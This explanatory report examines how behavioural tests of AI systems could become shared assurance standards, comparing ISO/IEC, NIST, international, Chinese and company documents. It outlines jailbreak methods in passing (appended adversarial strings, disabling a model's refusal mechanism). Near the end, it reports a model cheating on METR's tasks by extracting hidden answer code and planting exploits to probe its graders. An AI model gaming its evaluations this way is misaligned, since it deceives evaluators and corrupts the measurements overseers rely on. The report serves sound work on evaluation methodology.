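# Turning behavioural tests of AI systems into a shared assurance standard

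## What is a behavioural test, and what would it mean to standardise one?

A behavioural test of an AI system gives the system inputs or tasks and scores what it does, without needing to look inside the model. Some behavioural tests measure ability, such as whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions. Others measure conduct, such as how often a chatbot helps a user who asks for a phishing website. AI companies, government institutes, universities and private auditors all run these tests, often using their own methods. An assurance standard is an agreed document that specifies enough about the method, the reporting and the tester's competence that one party can rely on a test someone else ran. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible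 AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Official documents use "testing" and "evaluation" in different ways. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a possible testing standard, "evaluation" is the broader term, and "testing" is one way to evaluate, using a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures some characteristic. The UK public-sector framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* uses "testing" for checks on a whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, and "evaluation" for checks on the model at its centre. Other official documents use "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which many researchers would call a benchmark. A behavioural test is testing in NIST's sense.

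### The parts of a test

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. It could send the chatbot 500 harmful requests and report the percentage it complies with. Researchers call the attempt to provoke bad answers red teaming, and the percentage an attack success rate. This plan leaves eight things undecided.

Standardising a test requires defining the property to be measured, because "harmful" is too vague to count. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They point out that people tend to confuse whether the chatbot did what the user asked with whether the answer could hurt anyone. In one of their cases, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automated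 graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. A precise definition is not enough. The test also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property it claims to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that a tester could define a bad answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is exact but has nothing to do with safety.

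The test items, which are the individual prompts, can also fail to measure the intended property. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts written for an earlier study to break companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts at the first request, without any attack, but some of that compliance was surely ordinary help with acceptable requests.

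The next part of a test is the harness, the software that presents the items, gives the chatbot any tools and records its answers. Its settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the wording) and whether the developer's safeguards are on. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers tests of ability and not red teaming, but its warnings about settings apply here too. It warns that answers vary from run to run even at temperature zero, and that two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

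Elicitation is the tester's effort to get the system to show the most it can do. It can affect the result more than any other factor. Wan and colleagues put the same 520 requests to two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under two attacks. The first adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and a human annotator counted 4.2% and 5.0% of the answers as harmful. The second disables the internal feature the model relies on to refuse, and it raised the rate of answers counted as harmful by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the grader and the model. Elicitation also risks overfitting, where the tester tunes the prompts until they suit the particular items in the test. The International Network therefore advises testers to tune on one portion of the items, typically 70–80%, and to report results only on a separate portion.

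The grader decides which answers count, and may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated graders over identical answers. On the 520 answers from Llama-3 under the first attack, a classifier called HarmBench rated 1.9% harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool rated 7.7% harmful. HarmBench had missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool had flagged 34 answers that the human annotator did not count, 32 of them apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. On Llama-2, HarmBench gave the higher rate, 4.4% against 3.5% from OpenAI's tool. Llama-3 therefore looks safer than Llama-2 if the tester uses HarmBench, but less safe if the tester uses OpenAI's tool. However, the HarmBench difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels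 come from one annotator. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers from the two models, and their disagreement over the other 112 was enough to change which model looked safer.

A little algebra explains how one grader can mislead about two systems. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is

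measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two chatbots that both answer harmfully half the time, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The grader catches 90% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the second chatbot, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A tester who checked only the grader's overall accuracy would miss this difference in its errors.

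The metric turns graded answers into one number. When a grader scored answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a harmful rate of 4.6% by counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% by counting only 5s. The number of attempts matters even more. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported an "attack success rate" of 89% for one attack, using 392 answers per request, and 31% for its rival, using one answer per request.

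The next part is the acceptance criterion, the result that the system must reach to pass. Somebody has to choose it, because measurement cannot determine how much harm is tolerable. Under the UK framework, teams write down targets, such as a maximum error rate, at the planning stage. If the limit were 5% harmful answers, Llama-3 under the first attack would pass with HarmBench grading its answers and fail with OpenAI's tool grading the same answers.

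The last part is the report, which needs to give readers the model version, the provider, the settings, the grader and its cutoff, and a statement of uncertainty. The International Network also wants testers to keep full logs. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this matters because papers often leave it unclear how they computed their rates, and without very detailed records nobody can repair a bad comparison afterwards.

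### How much a standard fixes

A standard can fix any subset of these parts. Fixing more of them makes results from different laboratories more comparable, but it also makes the standard go out of date sooner.

| What the standard fixes | What a reader can then compare | What makes it age |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Why two figures differ | New settings that testers ought to disclose |
| Also the property, grader and metric | Answers judged by the same rule | The grading model's retirement; new kinds of harm |
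| Also the items, harness, settings and elicitation | Systems that faced the same questions in the same way | Items that leak into training data; scores that bunch near the top; new attacks |
| Also the acceptance criterion | Passes and failures | A threshold that every system clears, or that society no longer accepts |

Fixing everything can also understate what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The International Network advises keeping the grading constant in every comparison, but says that how strictly to fix the prompts and settings should depend on the purpose. NIST chose one of the lighter options in the table for its proposed testing standard. Its *Outline* describes a general framework because NIST considers the field to be moving too fast for a specific technical document.

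### Three kinds of standard

People who ask whether a chatbot "meets an AI standard" may have quite different documents in mind.

An organisational standard sets out how a company should manage AI. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Its publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister organisation for electrical technology. The standard requires a company to have policies, objectives and processes for responsible AI, and to check and improve them regularly. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A buyer can therefore learn something about a company's procedures from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not how often its chatbot gives harmful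 answers.

A test-method standard specifies how to run a test, as the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing does. A performance standard specifies what result is good enough, such as no more than 1% harmful answers on a named test.

ISO's drafting guide *Conformity assessment* (2025) advises authors to keep requirements, test methods and the rules for checking separate, so that people can use one without the others. A regulator may want to cite the requirement without specifying who checks it, and a buyer may want the test method without the pass mark. The guide allows a requirement and its test method to share a document, in separate sections, where results would not otherwise be repeatable. A limit on harmful answers looks like a clear case for that exception, given how a change of grader affected Llama-3's results.

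### Types of document

The type of an ISO document shows how much agreement it has. ISO's main product is the International Standard, which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity and can be a test method. ISO publishes a Technical Specification when work is still developing or experts cannot yet agree. People can use it and give feedback immediately, and ISO may later turn it into a full standard. ISO also publishes Publicly Available Specifications, which meet urgent needs and last six years at most, and Technical Reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

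One of three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes each harmonised standard for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed under Article 40 of the Act to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission announced the first such reference under the Act on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, that standard, EN 18286:2026, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It is therefore an organisational standard and does not determine whether a chatbot's test score is acceptable. A European standard is not necessarily a harmonised one. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European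 standard, and Slovenia's edition came out in May 2026, months before the AI Act had any harmonised standard.

An industry specification is a document that a company, association or consortium writes outside these official bodies. Others follow it because a contract requires them to or because they find it useful.

Many methods become standard without such a document. AdvBench, the collection of 520 harmful requests in the experiments above, was the most reused dataset in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Of those 76 papers, 53 borrowed an existing list of risk types and four proposed their own. Researchers adopted AdvBench from one another, along with its idea of what harm is, without any committee choosing it. For its testing draft, NIST planned to collect public comments and then submit the text to the US committee on AI standards. That committee may propose it to the joint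 ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, where national bodies negotiate the wording. This process is slow, but it produces a numbered edition and a committee that can revise it. Common use is faster and provides evidence from real users, but no one in particular is responsible for fixing a bad prompt.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, and running the test is only one step. According to the ISO guide, someone selects what to examine, gathers the evidence, reviews it and decides whether the requirements are met, then issues a statement of conformity. A laboratory may find that 500 sampled answers stayed under the ceiling, but a statement of conformity also implies that the sample and the test were adequate for the purpose.

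Accreditation assesses the laboratory or certifier, not the chatbot. An accreditation body examines the organisation and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks.

Most of what follows involves six parties. The method owner maintains the test items, the grader and the rules. The developer builds the chatbot. A testing laboratory runs the test, and a certifier reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. The regulator decides whether the law requires any of this, and the buyer decides whether to trust the outcome. ISO calls testing first-party when the developer tests its own chatbot, second-party when a buyer tests it, and third-party when the tester is an independent body with no interest in using the product. Under the ISO guide, authors should word requirements so that any of the three could do the checking.

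With AI, the roles overlap a good deal. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, Meta made both the models under test and one of the eight graders, Llama Guard 3. University researchers ran that comparison and published every grader's results side by side. But a buyer who receives a single percentage from a developer would have to ask who wrote the test and who made the grader.

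## Which AI testing methods have been written into standards so far?

Most of the documents on AI testing that standards bodies, institutes and companies had issued by late 2026 cover how to plan and record a test but leave the tester to choose the questions, the grader and the pass mark. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 also specifies question bank sizes and pass rates. Many of the other documents are drafts, and several are voluntary guidance that no standards committee has approved.

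### Process and paperwork

The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42, is developing the main international series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a Technical Specification published that November, gives an overview of the series. SC 42 wrote it with the subcommittee on software engineering, starting from an existing set of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Anyone who claims to follow Part 2 must use the test processes in those standards and produce the test documents they prescribe, such as plans and status reports.

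Under Part 2, risk determines what to test. The tester lists what could go wrong, estimates how severe and how likely each problem is, combines the two into a level of exposure, ranks the problems, and chooses a treatment for each. For a chatbot that might give harmful answers, the treatment could be a red-teaming exercise or a review of the training data. A company may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan, none of which requires testing.

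Part 2 adds two stages to ordinary software testing. Data quality testing examines the data behind the model, and model testing checks that the model performs acceptably in its intended use. Both usually come after developers have tested individual pieces of code and before they test how the pieces work together. A product with several models needs both stages for each model. Testers should repeat the model tests periodically once the product is in use, which matters for chatbots whose developers keep updating them.

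The tester decides what "acceptably" means. Two laboratories could therefore ask the same chatbot different questions, grade the answers by different rules, and both conform to Part 2. A buyer could use the laboratories' records to find out why their figures differ, but could not treat the figures as measurements of the same thing.

The term "test item" in Part 2 of the series is likely to confuse AI researchers. It refers to the thing being tested, such as a model or a whole system, whereas in AI benchmarking it usually means a single question.

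ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026) offers guidance on verifying and validating AI systems through formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a system will do), simulation and evaluation. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the needs of a particular use. A chatbot whose specification limits harmful answers to 5% would pass verification if it stayed under that limit. It might still fail validation in a hospital, where the few harmful answers could concern drug doses. Formal methods are of little use for chatbots at present since, according to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), formal verification of large models is not generally achievable.

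Sources differ on Part 3's status. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, announced that Parts 2 and 3 had advanced to the publication stage, but in August 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed Part 3 as a draft, numbered 42119-3.2:2026. Anyone citing Part 3 should check which version they have.

MLCommons also announced that both parts cite its benchmarks as "examples of standardized testing methodologies", which does not make them mandatory. ISO and IEC list separately the outside documents whose content a user must follow. ISO/IEC's Part 2 lists only two, both from the software-testing set, so a laboratory could conform without using any MLCommons benchmark. Part 3 offers guidance, so a citation there would not oblige anyone to run a particular benchmark either. MLCommons maintains a speed benchmark, MLPerf, and a safety benchmark,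 AILuminate, and did not specify in its announcement which of them the two parts cite. In either case, a company would be wrong to advertise a good AILuminate result as meeting an ISO standard.

NIST's outline also focuses on process, with a planned framework to help organisations set objectives, turn them into measurable criteria and choose suitable methods. The methods would go into an appendix, which NIST expects to be incomplete. NIST warns that tests may never fully settle some heavily debated objectives, including some related to ethical behaviour.

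The most concrete part of the outline covers the test report, in which testers would explain what they could and could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, why they made their main choices, and how the results might go out of date. NIST expects these explanations to be longer than in other fields, because AI results are often probabilities that readers can easily misread. The framework would also warn against measuring the wrong object. For example, a company can't establish that its product is secure by testing only the model, because an attacker could also go through the surrounding infrastructure.

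NIST has made more progress on documentation than on testing. It began a "zero draft" on each, a preliminary text that NIST writes and then hands to standards committees. In July 2026 the documentation draft became a full public draft, listing fields that developers should or could fill in when they describe a model or dataset to the public. At the end of that month the testing draft was still only an outline. One plausible reason is that companies can fill in the same form without agreeing on how to measure harm.

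Another NIST draft, the *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), encourages organisations to build their own tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It came out in August and describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment. The organisation puts its system through a set of "events" and collects data on whatever it wants to measure. NIST made the framework customisable because AI has so many uses. A hospital and a bank that both follow it would probably design different tests, and each might learn more than it would from a common one. But a buyer could not use the results to compare the two organisations' chatbots.

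### Automated benchmarks

NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, gives more detailed advice on automated benchmarks, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It sets out practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers both language models and agents (systems that use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves). The practices are voluntary, and NIST describes them as preliminary. During the comment period, which ended on 31 March 2026, NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging.

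The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators who run benchmarks written by others. The Network completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide takes three principles from NIST: a test should allow fair comparisons, resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, and cost no more than it needs to. These principles often conflict. For example, adding a company's own instructions and long conversations to a test makes it more like real use, but makes the score harder to compare with another company's. The Network leaves evaluators to decide how to balance the principles.

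Its advice is firmest on elicitation. Evaluators should begin with a few questions, typically two to five, to see how the model behaves before they use the separate tuning and reporting sets described earlier. The Network calls failure to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Similarly, "test data" in ISO and IEC's Part 2 must not overlap with the data developers use to train a model or choose between candidate models.

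The Network recommends that evaluators check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample of answers, but it does not specify how large the sample should be or how much agreement is enough. Graders can agree on most answers and still rank two models differently, as they did with Llama-2 and Llama-3, so an evaluator could follow this advice and still get a ranking wrong.

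The choice of metric is also open. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and the evaluator gives it five attempts. The evaluator could report any of the following:

| How the evaluator combines five attempts | Expected score on the problem |
|---|---|
| The average of the attempts | 30% |
| Solved if at least one attempt succeeds | 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% |
| Solved if most attempts succeed | about 16% |

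Each method can suit some purpose. Someone worried about misuse may care whether a model can ever solve the problem, while a customer needs it to succeed most of the time. The Network asks evaluators to choose a method that fits what they want to measure and to document which one they used. If two evaluators choose different methods, readers can then see why one reports 83% and the other 16%.

Evaluators should also report their uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. NIST has published a separate report, AI 800-3, on how to calculate it. The report recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger set of possible questions. NIST applied this method to 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

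The Network's suggested check for degraded models uses too few questions to be very informative. A hosting company may serve a model in a degraded form, for instance because it has compressed the model to save money. The Network suggests that evaluators use their small exploratory set to check that results are broadly in line with the developer's published scores, and investigate large differences. But with only five questions, a model that is working properly and has a published score of 80% would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. A larger set would make the check more useful, but an independent evaluator would then be relying more heavily on the developer's own figures.

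The guide also leaves out much of behavioural testing. It excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as sending a chatbot 500 of them and counting its bad answers. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, assessments that need specialist expertise, and uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task compared with, say, an internet search. Tests of agents are excluded too, and the Network refers their evaluators to NIST's AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The guide covers how to produce a score but excludes how to interpret the results.

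On 24 November 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The NIST centre responsible for AI 800-2 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre also helps to produce test questions, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, worked with the centre on DualChem, which has 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. DualChem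 specifies which questions to ask, which NIST's guidance on benchmarks does not. However, it is one company's benchmark and not a standard, and Scale has withheld the data so that models cannot learn the questions in advance.

### Red teaming and generative AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming for all types of AI system. According to its project description, it will include definitions, guidance on identifying risks and routes of attack, and procedures for planning an exercise and reporting the findings. ISO and IEC registered it as a Technical Specification project on 15 April 2025, and the Serbian standards institute's catalogue still showed it at that stage in March 2026.

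The guidance in Part 7 will be "technology-agnostic", which suggests it will not prescribe particular attacks. That would keep it useful as attacks change. But two teams could follow the same planning and reporting procedures and still reach opposite conclusions about a model because one knew a better attack.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is the closest of the four parts to an ordinary chatbot test. It will cover red teaming and benchmarking of systems that generate text from a text prompt. The proposal defines red teaming as attacking a system through its prompts, which excludes model inversion, where an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model, and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data beforehand. Unlike red teaming, benchmarking scores the answers against a target or criteria chosen in advance. The proposers want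 to explain the strengths and limits of both methods because many AI safety institutes already combine them.

The case for Part 8 is that testers currently assess generative AI inconsistently. The proposers report that industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for a standard approach. They also consider Part 2 and the work on verification and validation too general, because both apply to every kind of AI system.

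Singapore promoted Part 8 at an SC 42 meeting it hosted in April 2026. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, calls it "a new international standard" and the first of its kind for generative AI. However, the British Standards Institution lists it as "NP TS", a new proposal for a Technical Specification, and the introduction to ISO/IEC's Part 2 also labels it a Technical Specification. Unless SC 42 has since changed the project's type, Part 8 is a proposed Technical Specification, which has less authority than a full International Standard. The agencies may have been using "international standard" in its everyday sense, as the release also calls Part 8 a "proposed standard".

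This difference matters to a regulator or buyer who wants to cite Part 8, because a Technical Specification has less agreement behind it than an International Standard. The project was already under way five months before Singapore's announcement, when Part 2 referred to it, but it still has to pass the usual ballots.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends ways for outside evaluators to test both the capabilities and the safeguards of leading models. The International Network left out safeguard testing. OpenAI observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would, and it hopes its recommendations will inform emerging standards. Developers have useful experience because they see how outside tests of their models go wrong, but they also have an interest in the results. A standards committee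 that wanted to adopt OpenAI's recommendations would therefore have good reason to ask independent evaluators whether they agree.

### Question counts and pass marks

The Singaporean agencies expect Part 8 to make results more reproducible and comparable. But under the proposal, ISO/IEC would describe what a good assessment should cover without giving "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. China took the opposite approach in GB/T 45654-2025, its national standard for generative AI services, which sets both the size of the question banks and the pass rates. (The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory.)

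The number of questions matters because a bad system can pass a short test by luck. Imagine a rule that allows at most 5% harmful answers, and a chatbot whose true rate is 6%, so that it ought to fail. If the questions are an independent random sample of the relevant requests, its chance of passing is:

| Number of questions | Chance that the chatbot passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44% |
| 500 | 20% |
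| 2,000 | 3% |

A developer who may choose the number of questions can choose 100. If the developer may also repeat the test with new questions and report only the best result, the chatbot has about an 82% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A minimum number of questions prevents developers from choosing too small a test, and requiring them to report every run would address selective reporting.

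But a large question bank does not make a test valid. If many of the questions are harmless, as some of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts discussed earlier were, a bank of 2,000 will very precisely measure the wrong thing. A fixed pass rate has a similar weakness, because its meaning depends on how hard the questions are. Two companies could both reach the required rate on banks of the required size even if one asked much easier questions.

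A government can set a pass rate for its own country based on how much harm it is willing to tolerate. SC 42 would have to find a figure acceptable to national bodies with different laws and different ideas of harmful speech, and more than 35 of these bodies were due to attend the Singapore meeting. This may be partly why the proposers of Part 8 left numbers out of it. National regulators could still add their own numbers to an international method, much as ISO's drafting guide recommends keeping test methods separate from requirements.

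### The documents compared

The eight parts of a test are the property, items, harness, elicitation, grader, metric, acceptance criterion and report. In the table below, "requires" means that a tester must do something to claim conformity, and "recommends" means that a tester can claim conformity without doing it.

| Document | Stage | Parts it fixes or gives advice on | Parts it leaves to the tester |
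|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Technical Specification, November 2025 | Requires a general test process and a documented report | The other seven parts |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft in August 2026 | Offers guidance on processes for verification and validation | All eight parts, within that guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Technical Specification in preparation in March 2026 | Will offer guidance on planning red teaming and on the report | Probably the choice of attacks, the grader, the metric and the acceptance criterion |
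| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Proposed Technical Specification | Will describe what the items should cover, how to interpret results and how to report them | The number of items and other quantitative details |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Recommends practices for choosing and running benchmarks, and for the report | The choice of benchmark and the acceptance criterion |
| NIST outline on testing | Still an outline in July 2026 | Would define common terms and the contents of the report | The choice of method |
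| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Draft, August 2026 | Recommends a four-stage way to design an assessment | The content of the assessment |
| International Network guide | Voluntary guidance, July 2026 | Recommends separate items for tuning, the same grader and scoring rules for all systems compared, and a detailed report | The choice of benchmark, the settings, the metric and the acceptance criterion |
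| OpenAI playbook | Company guidance, May 2026 | Recommends ways to design third-party tests | All eight parts, since the advice binds nobody |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese national standard | Sets the number of items and the acceptance criterion | The wording of individual items |

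## What would a common standard give that separate methods do not?

People who want common standards for AI testing claim four benefits. Results from different testers would become comparable, companies would repeat fewer tests, developers would know what the law expects of them, and buyers could hire a tester without first studying its methods. The evidence on comparability comes from AI, while the best evidence on repeated tests comes from chemical testing. There is little direct evidence yet about a market for AI testing.

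### Comparable results

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

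The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down in its notes for later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and handles long conversations by compaction, which means replacing earlier material with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

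| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six, and the two come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. The harness mattered more than the effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

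OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with one that kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products. It benefits from the higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the claim that these settings matter a great deal.

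ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. If every company uses its own memory system, a higher score could come from a better model or from a better memory system, and nobody could tell which.

A standard would have to specify what a system may carry over from one move to the next, including whether it keeps its private reasoning and what happens when the history gets too long. A committee could allow only one arrangement, or define two and require testers to name the one they used. Defining both seems better, because a researcher comparing models and a customer choosing a finished product want to know different things.

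ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard with clear labels, and it did so without a committee. But the labels were easily lost when other people repeated the numbers. TNW found that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points, not 92. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. A standard could require companies that claim conformity to print the harness beside the score, but it would not bind journalists.

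Cheating caused a different problem when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to check its work.

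METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Two laboratories with identical recordings of the model's work could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 24. A standard would have to fix how cheating affects the score. This is easier to settle than the memory question because it concerns grading, which the International Network wants testers to keep constant in every comparison. METR's usual rule would be an obvious candidate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting figure of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly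 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The rule would not be enough by itself, because a laboratory that fails to notice a cheating attempt will count it as a success. The standard would also have to specify how to detect cheating. It would have to standardise the wording of the tasks too, since METR believes that prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats.

Even then, the laboratories might agree on a number that doesn't measure what they want. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut gets the same mark as a model that couldn't solve it. Throwing out those attempts avoids this, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge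 that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A common scoring rule would have made METR's figure easier to compare with other laboratories' figures, but METR would still have needed that other evidence.

### Fewer repeated tests

A company that sells a new pesticide in Europe, North America and Asia has to give safety data to regulators in each region. If each regulator insisted on its own test methods, the company would have to repeat some experiments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a system to prevent this. Its Test Guidelines are agreed methods for testing chemicals, which have to pass validation before adoption. There are about 150 of them, according to a presentation from Concawe, a research association of European oil companies.

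The guidelines save money because of a legal commitment called the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under a 1981 OECD decision, if a laboratory in one member country follows the Test Guidelines and the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, its data "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". Governments monitor whether laboratories comply with the principles. The commitment covers only the data, so two countries can accept the same study and still disagree about whether to allow the pesticide. Non-members can also join, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had done so by the time of the OECD's latest estimate.

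The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals produces net savings of about €309.5 million a year. Business at OECD, an industry body, still gives that figure on its *Chemicals Committee* page, beside its priorities for 2025.

About two-thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides. The OECD's calculation for these amounts to

annual saving = N × C × r × (k − 1),

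where N is the number of new pesticides a year, C is the cost of testing one, r is the share of the data that a second region would refuse if there were no common system, and k is the number of regions where the company sells the product. The OECD used 11 pesticides, €21.5 million each, a refusal rate of 35% and 3.5 regions:

11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ €207 million.

It made similar calculations for industrial chemicals and for biocides (products such as disinfectants), added some savings from shared paperwork, and subtracted €8.4 million for staff, travel and meetings. The total does not include the roughly 32,700 animals a year that the OECD estimates laboratories no longer need to test new industrial chemicals.

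The refusal rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody can observe how much data countries would reject without the system, so the OECD relied on surveys of the three industries in April 2018. If the true rate for pesticides were half as high, the saving on them would also halve, to about €103 million. The respondents benefit from the system and may have overestimated its value. But the OECD considers its rates conservative because it doubts that countries would accept 65–70% of data from tests that used someone else's method. The OECD also assumes that every company that registers a product in one region registers it in the others.

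The estimate is much higher than the €177 million a year in the OECD's 2010 report, partly because it includes €61 million for biocides, which the earlier report left out. The increase therefore does not show that the system became that much better.

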